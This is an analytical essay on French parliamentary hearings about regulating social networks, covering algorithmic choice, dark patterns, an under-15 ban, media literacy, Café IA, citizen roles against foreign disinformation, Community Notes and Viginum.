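A Stanford group led by Francis Fukuyama, whose optimism about democracy Babinet says he once shared, had already proposed the idea in 2020 under the name "middleware". The following year Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law, raised difficult questions about it, including who would pay for the new services and what would happen to the data of users' friends. An outside company that ranked Léa's Facebook feed would see posts from people who had never agreed to share them with it. Cambridge Analytica got much of its data through an app with that kind of access. Bluesky largely avoids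 this privacy problem because its posts are public.

Most people keep the default settings, so few may bother to choose, and those who do could pick something more partisan. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked Twitter posts by what users said they wanted to see, the feed became less angry and hostile but risked reinforcing echo chambers. Babinet did not address these objections before the deputies.

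### Writing law for the interface

A right to choose has little effect if users struggle to find the button. Babinet told the TikTok inquiry that platforms have an infinite capacity to bend the law through dark patterns, and two days later he called for courts to convict companies that use them. He recommended *Careless People*, a memoir by former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams, to any deputy who still believed the platforms wished users well.

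He often brings up cookie banners. European law requires websites to ask before they track visitors. Most do, but they make accepting much easier than refusing, so people usually click "accept". He said lawmakers who thought in code would have required a single setting, probably in the browser, that people could choose once. He had a similar complaint about the right to retrieve one's personal data. Meta provides the data in a compressed file that he considers unusable without programming skills.

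The Commission proposed something close to the browser idea in 2017, but governments and the European Parliament never agreed on the text, and it abandoned the proposal in 2025. That November it tried again, with a plan to make websites obey preferences that users set in their browsers. The obstacle seems to have been politics more than a lack of technical thinking.

Ordinary enforcement can also fix an interface, though slowly. Denis told the inquiry that her authority had fined TikTok €5 million because its website made refusing cookies harder than accepting them, and that the company had since complied. The authority was only then turning to mobile apps, where most people use TikTok. The DSA bans deceptive interfaces on platforms, and the Commission used that ban to fine X over its check marks.

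### Opening the networks or replacing them

Cattan wants to go further than Babinet and change the structure of the networks. He told the Assemblée nationale that a social network should be an infrastructure to which companies, associations and public services can attach their own tools. He presented this as a continuation of CNNum's 2022 report on the attention economy, *Votre attention, s'il vous plaît !*, which dealt with economic regulation in terms of its effects on society.

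His main remedies are portability and interoperability. A user who leaves a network has to download their data and move it themselves. Cattan would make the new network responsible for ensuring that the user loses nothing, much as a telephone company takes over a new customer's number. Interoperability would let people on different networks keep talking to each other, which removes the main reason for staying on one they dislike. The DMA already requires it for the largest messaging services, but not for social networks. Cattan pointed out that Meta uses ActivityPub, the open protocol on which Mastodon runs, so the technical obstacle can be overcome.

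Vincent Champain prefers to build new platforms. His Observatoire du long terme had just published a report on the manipulation of opinion, which recommends European "counter-platforms". Babinet called it "our report" before the committee, although Champain named Richard Robert as its rapporteur. Champain thought a group of European media companies could run such a network but a state could not, because nobody wants to chat in a state-owned café. He admitted that Bluesky, which already lets people filter out bots and abusive users, has trouble attracting people.

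Guillaume Bigot, a deputy for the Rassemblement national, wanted sovereign French-language platforms. His best argument was that French creators depend on American companies, which can change their terms of use and cut off a creator's income overnight, with no appeal. European rules have not ended that power.

Babinet replied to Bigot that the time for launching new social networks had passed. The French search engine Qwant had failed to catch up with Google, and the leading networks' algorithms were now too sophisticated for a newcomer to compete with directly. He saw an opening only in the AI-powered networks he expected to emerge, and only if Europe first unified its capital markets and its rules. He overstated the American advantage when he said that US states have been forbidden to legislate on the internet since 1993, since California has its own online privacy law.

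Sophia Chikirou, of La France insoumise, told the witnesses they were avoiding the real question of who owns the platforms and the data. She wanted the internet to be at least partly a free public service. She also wanted platforms, like broadcasters, to need prior authorisation, on conditions set by the state. Babinet agreed that many people cannot afford internet access. But he said storing data in Europe would not change the algorithms, that the DSA already worked as a charter for platforms, and that too strict a charter could lead to censorship.

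He did not really answer her on who should own the networks, and Twitter under Musk suggests that the owner matters. Champain had a better reply, that the United States owns most of these companies and suffers from the same problems. National ownership would not change a business model based on selling attention.

### Pseudonymity

Champain's report also recommends a form of pseudonymity that would keep the benefits of anonymity but deny bots and foreign trolls the same rights as real people. Babinet told the committee that he firmly opposed lifting pseudonymity. He regards being able to speak without revealing one's identity as an almost constitutional principle. He does support digital identity for public services, with strong safeguards against abuse.

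The two men may disagree less than this suggests, because Champain was not asking people to post under their legal names. The important question is whether anyone would keep a register linking pseudonyms to people. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company, and the country's constitutional court struck down the rule a year later.

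Denis told the TikTok inquiry about a safer way to check ages. An independent third party certifies that someone is old enough, without telling the website who they are or knowing which site they are visiting. A similar certificate could show that an account belongs to a real person, which would address much of Champain's concern without the register that makes his idea dangerous.

### The age limit

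Babinet disagreed most sharply with Laure Miller, the TikTok inquiry's rapporteur, who favoured banning social networks for children under 15. He would consider a ban up to the age of six and wants adults to supervise young children's screen use. He objected that a limit of 15 would imply that the networks are safe after that age, which he likened to saying that cigarettes are dangerous only before 15. He also thought that platforms welcomed the debate because it drew attention away from their practices, and that parents' own screen use mattered more to children.

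Miller used the comparison against Babinet's argument, pointing out that France campaigns against smoking at every age and also forbids sales to minors, yet nobody concludes that tobacco is harmless to adults. She was right about the logic of the analogy. Babinet replied with a political prediction, that society is too easily satisfied with a ban and would stop there. The inquiry's chair, Arthur Delaporte, gave him some support by noting that some of the young people who had killed themselves were 16.

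According to *Report of the parliamentary committee of enquiry* (Blocman, 2025), the inquiry's report of 11 September 2025 made 43 proposals, including a social media ban for under-15s that exempted messaging services, a digital curfew from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. and health warnings in advertisements for social networks. It also called for stricter use of the DSA, transparent algorithms and a European duty of "algorithmic pluralism", modelled on the pluralism expected of the media. The proposed pluralism duty is close to Babinet's own aims.

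The ban was the part that parliament took up, in a bill that Miller introduced. A 2023 law requiring parental consent below 15 never took effect because it lacked the Commission's approval. RTL's *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux avant 15 ans* (2026) reported in early July that the Commission thought parts of the new bill encroached on the DSA. Parliament adopted the bill anyway on 21 July, to apply to new accounts from 1 September and to existing ones from January 2027.

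The Constitutional Council struck down the ban on 14 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026), the judges accepted the aim of protecting minors but found the ban too general because it did not distinguish between platforms by their features, content or risks. They also objected that everyone would have to prove their age without sufficient privacy guarantees. The first objection is close to Babinet's view that lawmakers should deal with what platforms do, whatever the user's age.

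The government wants to try again. Journal de l'Economie's *Réseaux sociaux pour les moins de 15 ans* (2026) reported on the day of the ruling that a new text was in preparation. That text may have to wait. According to Loupia's *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux mineurs* (2026), the Commission asked Austria at the end of October to delay its own ban for at least a year while the EU adopts common rules. The Commission takes the same position on other national bills that compete with those rules, and France has no assurance of an exception.

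## Digital literacy, Café IA and who should counter disinformation

Babinet thinks social networks harm adults as well as children, so a remedy confined to schools would miss most of the people he worries about. He also doubts that schools could provide an effective remedy even for children.

### What schools can do

In December 2022, Babinet told the Assemblée nationale that French teachers had sixty missions, compared with an OECD average of seventeen. He attributed the figures to education officials but cited no document. He said nobody can perform well at sixty things, and preferred the Danish system, where he said civil society shares the work with schools. He speaks in classrooms himself through the scheme "100 000 entrepreneurs", and said he was always surprised by how sealed off schools were from the rest of society.

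The deputy Ségolène Amiot could not follow Babinet's argument. She said that he wanted outsiders to help teach about the media while he described French higher education as decaying, and that he was sitting next to a university teacher. Babinet replied that schools needed reform but that giving teachers more duties would not achieve it. He did not address the practical difficulty that someone in the school has to choose, brief and supervise the outsiders.

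By June 2025 he had added another reason, telling the Assemblée nationale's TikTok inquiry that generative AI was already changing the networks and that the knowledge people need now changes too fast for the way French state education works. Schools and associations had been teaching "netiquette", a code of good manners online, since before social networks existed, and the problem remained. This is a good argument against lessons on particular apps, but a weaker one against teaching people to check who published a claim and why, because that habit goes out of date much more slowly.

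Many outside organisations already work in schools. Marie-Laure Denis told the same inquiry that her data protection authority had run more than 120 educational events in nine regions in 2022 and 2023. Laure Miller, the rapporteur, had heard from so many such organisations that the effort seemed scattered to her, and she asked whether one of them should take over. Jean Cattan of CNNum wanted the state to bring the associations together and support them, but not necessarily to do the work itself.

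Asma Mhalla's answer in 2022 was broader. She wanted more money for Clemi, the public body that trains teachers in media education, so that every pupil would get its courses. She also wanted to reach adults, because the people who spread conspiracy theories are generally not teenagers. She warned against purely technical training, because people need history, philosophy and geopolitics to understand what they read. She agreed with Babinet that schools should open up to civil society.

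Babinet also referred the deputies to *Internet : le péril jeune ?*, a 2020 Institut Montaigne report that drew on a survey of about 3,000 people aged 11 to 20. He didn't detail its proposals on young people, the media and truth, and said only that they went in a similar direction to a white paper by Reporters Without Borders. The white paper aimed to strengthen journalists' rights and duties, and proposed a "media pass" for people aged 15 to 24, modelled on France's culture pass.

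Teaching people to judge information seems to work, provided it lasts long enough. In *Media literacy interventions improve resilience to misinformation* (2024), Guanxiong Huang, Wufan Jia and Wenting Yu pooled 49 experiments with about 81,000 participants. The average benefit was 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for an educational intervention, and courses with several sessions did better than those with only one.

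Two field experiments in the Indian state of Bihar suggest that longer teaching works better. For *Educative interventions to combat misinformation* (2021), Sumitra Badrinathan sent teachers into people's homes for an hour during the 2019 election campaign. On average, the visit did not make people better at spotting false stories. In *Countering misinformation early* (2025), Priyadarshi Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues gave teenagers four lessons over about 14 weeks, in a trial with more than 13,500 students. The students became better at telling true health news from false. Four months later, they were still better at this and at judging political news, and their parents had improved too. The two trials also differed in age group and subject, so length may not fully explain the difference in results. The teenagers' lessons took place in community libraries, which fits Babinet's view that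 schoolteachers need not do this work.

### Café IA

For adults, Babinet's main practical answer is Café IA. Dujardin, in *Organiser un Café IA en milieu scolaire*, traces the format to science and philosophy cafés and dates the programme to President Macron's request to CNNum in May 2024. A group meets for 45 to 90 minutes to discuss one subject, and nobody needs to be an expert. The Académie de Paris, the capital's education authority, has a version for school staff. It suggests showing clips of experts and then asking people what they fear, want or do not understand, and reminds hosts that trainers will give answers later, where answers exist.

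Many hosts are *conseillers numériques*, advisers in a state scheme that helps people with digital tools. According to ANCT's *Les actualités du dispositif Conseiller numérique* (2026), a newsletter from the government agency for regional development, by February 2026 more than a thousand people had taken the course on running a café. The state pays for the course, and the agency was paying for 1,000 AI kits for hosts. The Café IA team keeps an online map of hosts and events. Related schemes include a plan to hold debates at street markets in 100 communes, which the ANCT advertised to its advisers, and a national AI week in May 2026 that aimed for 1,500 events.

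The government aims to reach two million people by 2027. The published figures are mostly counts of hosts, kits and planned events, so it is hard to tell from them how many people came. Nobody appears to have measured whether those who did come know more about AI afterwards or believe fewer false stories. The Bihar results give some reason for doubt, since a single café lasts about as long as the home visit that failed. But it would be fairer to judge a café on whether people leave with a more realistic idea of AI and keep talking about it, since it isn't a course in spotting falsehoods.

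The purpose of the cafés is also unclear. Babinet described them to the TikTok inquiry as a citizens' agora, where people could agree on common practices and shed their fantasies about what AI can do. The government treated them more like a training campaign, listing them in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale among measures to get the whole population to adopt AI. The French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) likewise refers to spreading AI through society without creating a new digital divide. These aims can coexist for a while, but they would conflict if participants in a café concluded that their town hall or school should not use AI at all.

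The programme has outlasted CNNum, and the state was still training hosts in 2026. Cattan had stopped running the programme by January 2026, when Panthéon-Sorbonne (2026) listed the job among his past posts.

### A "Swiss army" of citizens

Babinet has a much larger ambition for Café IA. He told the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee that its long-term aim was to produce a kind of "armée suisse", like Switzerland's militia of part-time citizen soldiers. Its members would stand between the executive and the population as lookouts for democracy, and would decide, for the common good, what counts as foreign interference.

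Babinet argued that someone had to identify foreign campaigns, but that if a ministry or government agency did it, even one with far more money, people in France and abroad would accuse it of interfering. He concluded that only citizens could give other citizens a judgement they would regard as impartial.

The first half of this is persuasive. Two weeks before the hearing, Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, had claimed that the head of French foreign intelligence asked him to silence conservative voices before Romania's election. The intelligence agency denied it, but whether or not the accusation was true, it was easy to make and hard to disprove.

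The second half is weaker, because Babinet did not say who would choose the members. If the government appoints them, the original suspicion returns. If they volunteer, the keenest partisans and the best-organised groups will be the first to join. Even harmless consultations attract an unrepresentative public. When CIANum (2026), CNNum's successor, asked people online about their priorities, 6,122 took part, and more of them came from Paris than from any other department, although the Nord has more inhabitants. Drawing lots would be the best protection against capture. France did this in 2019 for its citizens' convention on the climate, but the 150 members had months to learn their subject.

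A response to disinformation during an election campaign cannot take months. The documents stolen from Macron's campaign appeared online on the evening of Friday 5 May 2017, and France voted that Sunday. Deciding whether such a leak is a foreign operation also takes technical work on accounts and servers, and sometimes classified intelligence. A citizens' corps could hardly do that in a weekend, but it could more plausibly check the evidence afterwards and say whether the state had been honest about it.

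France already has a volunteer corps with a similar name and a more limited role. A 2024 law on regulating the digital space created a *réserve citoyenne du numérique*, a digital branch of the state's civic reserve, to help combat online hate and to support education and better information online. Its members have no power to rule on what is interference. Because the reserve is a state scheme, it also lacks the independence central to Babinet's proposal.

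Babinet also wants citizens to debug public services and look for bias in the state's algorithms. He mentioned Parcoursup, which allocates university places, and OpenFisca, which calculates taxes and benefits. He said that neither uses AI, yet people distrust both, and that more sophisticated systems will make the distrust worse. This is the better half of his idea, because audits have no urgent deadline and other people can rerun the code to check the results. But auditors would need access to more than code. The government published Parcoursup's central algorithm in 2018, and much of the argument since has been about how individual universities rank their applicants.

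### What Wikipedia proves

In 2022 Babinet proposed a less formal role for citizens. He thought the DSA's preventive approach would require platforms to moderate content with their users, as Wikipedia does. He anticipated the objection that Wikipedia is unreliable, and said that work at the University of Oxford had found fewer errors per page in Wikipedia than in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

The best-known comparison, *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (2005), found the opposite. *Nature* asked experts to review 42 pairs of science articles without knowing which encyclopaedia each came from. They found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four per article against three. Serious errors were equally rare in both, and *Britannica* disputed the method. Wikipedia did well in a 2012 Oxford pilot study by Imogen Casebourne and colleagues. The foundation behind Wikipedia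 paid for that study, and the researchers warned that they had looked at too few articles to generalise. Babinet could safely have said that Wikipedia comes surprisingly close to *Britannica* in accuracy.

He also said that Wikipedia had set up cross-party committees to moderate pages about politicians. Its contributors elect individual arbitrators, and parties have no seats. Still, his instinct about mixing political camps was sound. Feng Shi and colleagues found in *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019) that articles edited by politically diverse groups tended to be of higher quality than those edited by people who mostly agreed.

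X has built a system on a similar principle. Under Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or not. A note does not win by majority vote. The program models each rating roughly as

rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

Here μ is the average rating, i(user) is how generous that person usually is, and the product at the end measures how well the note suits that person's political viewpoint. The remaining term, i(note), is the note's appeal beyond its own camp. X generally shows a note only if i(note) reaches about 0.4. If one side loves a note and the other hates it, the product accounts for most of the ratings and i(note) stays low.

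This addresses how to stop partisans from taking over, a question the "Swiss army" leaves open. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that once a note appeared, a post received almost half as many further reposts and likes as it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, notes reduced reposts by only about 12 per cent, because most sharing happens before the note appears.

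The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined about 1.7 million Community Notes in 2025 and found that X had published fewer than one in ten. Requiring agreement between camps keeps out partisan notes, but it also delays or blocks accurate ones on the most divisive subjects, which a foreign campaign would choose to target. The method is therefore useful alongside professional fact-checking but would be a poor replacement for it. The Académie des technologies wants the state to treat fact-checking and the upkeep of Wikipedia as missions of general interest and to fund them.

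### Labels and alerts

The journalist Laurent Guimier thinks his own profession should do more of the work of countering disinformation. He said the border between information and propaganda had disappeared, because anyone can call themselves a journalist and, with AI, write like one. He long opposed letting any institution judge journalists' conduct, but now thinks some form of authentication, labelling or professional discipline is needed to distinguish real media from opinion groups.

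Vincent Champain supported the idea and compared it to the medical profession's governing body. He thought it should be European, because the opposition in any one country would denounce a national scheme as thought control. He was soon proved right. In November 2025, Macron spoke in favour of labels awarded by media professionals, and conservative outlets and politicians accused him of planning a "ministry of truth". He had to promise that there would be no state label. This also supports Babinet's point about agencies, since even a scheme that the state would not have run drew the accusation.

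Guimier also proposed an "Alerte infox", a national warning about a false story, modelled on the child abduction alert that French media broadcast. Sophia Chikirou answered that people would spend their days receiving alerts. But France has used the abduction alert only a few dozen times since 2006, and an equally rare warning might suit a forged document on the eve of a vote. Someone would still have to decide which falsehood deserved it, and the warning would bring the story to people who had never heard of it. General warnings have a drawback too. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Emma Hoes and colleagues found that common measures against false news also made people more doubtful of true news.

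### Viginum and hitting back

Babinet distrusts government agencies, but he wants to strengthen one of them, Viginum, which reports to the prime minister through the national security secretariat. He told the foreign affairs committee that Viginum would soon ask parliament for more money and that an increase was essential. Champain called its work exemplary but its resources limited.

Viginum's remit avoids some of the trouble he predicts. The service looks for foreign involvement and for misleading content that is spread artificially or automatically. It does not rule on what French citizens may say, and it cannot order a platform to delete anything. A committee chaired by a member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, monitors its work. Viginum also publishes many of its findings, such as its 2024 reports on "Portal Kombat", a network of pro-Russian websites, so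 journalists and researchers can check them without having to trust the prime minister. The citizens Babinet has in mind could do this checking too, which would make his support for Viginum largely consistent with his distrust of the executive.

That distrust is harder to reconcile with his call for France to arm itself "literally". He said the country had the means to run disinformation and counter-disinformation operations and needed only to use them. He also thought defenders had an advantage, because they can share tools and open-source software while attackers must keep their methods secret. Champain had told the same committee that attack was generally easier than defence in this field. Babinet is probably right about cybersecurity software, but the advantage is less obvious for false stories, because a correction has to reach people who have already seen them.

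His example was Mali, where he said Russian trolls had spread disinformation on a massive scale without an equivalent response from the French army, with disastrous results. Yet there had been some covert response. In December 2020 Facebook removed a network of fake accounts that it linked to people associated with the French military, along with Russian networks, after the two sides had argued in Mali and the Central African Republic. Researchers at Graphika and Stanford found that neither side had won much of an audience. The French accounts had also given Moscow a ready answer to any French complaint about trolls.

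France did better when it showed its evidence. In April 2022 its army released drone footage of what it said were Russian mercenaries burying bodies near a base at Gossi that French troops had just left, apparently to blame the French for a massacre. The deputy Laetitia Saint-Paul was looking for something similar when she asked the witnesses for methods both offensive and ethical, such as chatbots that use reliable sources to answer rumours. Since September 2025 the foreign ministry has also openly rebutted false claims through an X account called French Response.

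Babinet told Saint-Paul that the question was complex and that in such conflicts the first battle might be easy to win but the war almost impossible. He did not say whether French operations should use fake accounts or who would supervise them. French military doctrine confines influence operations to theatres abroad, but users in Paris can see a French-language post written for readers in Bamako within minutes. His citizen lookouts, if they did their job, would then have to report the French post as interference.
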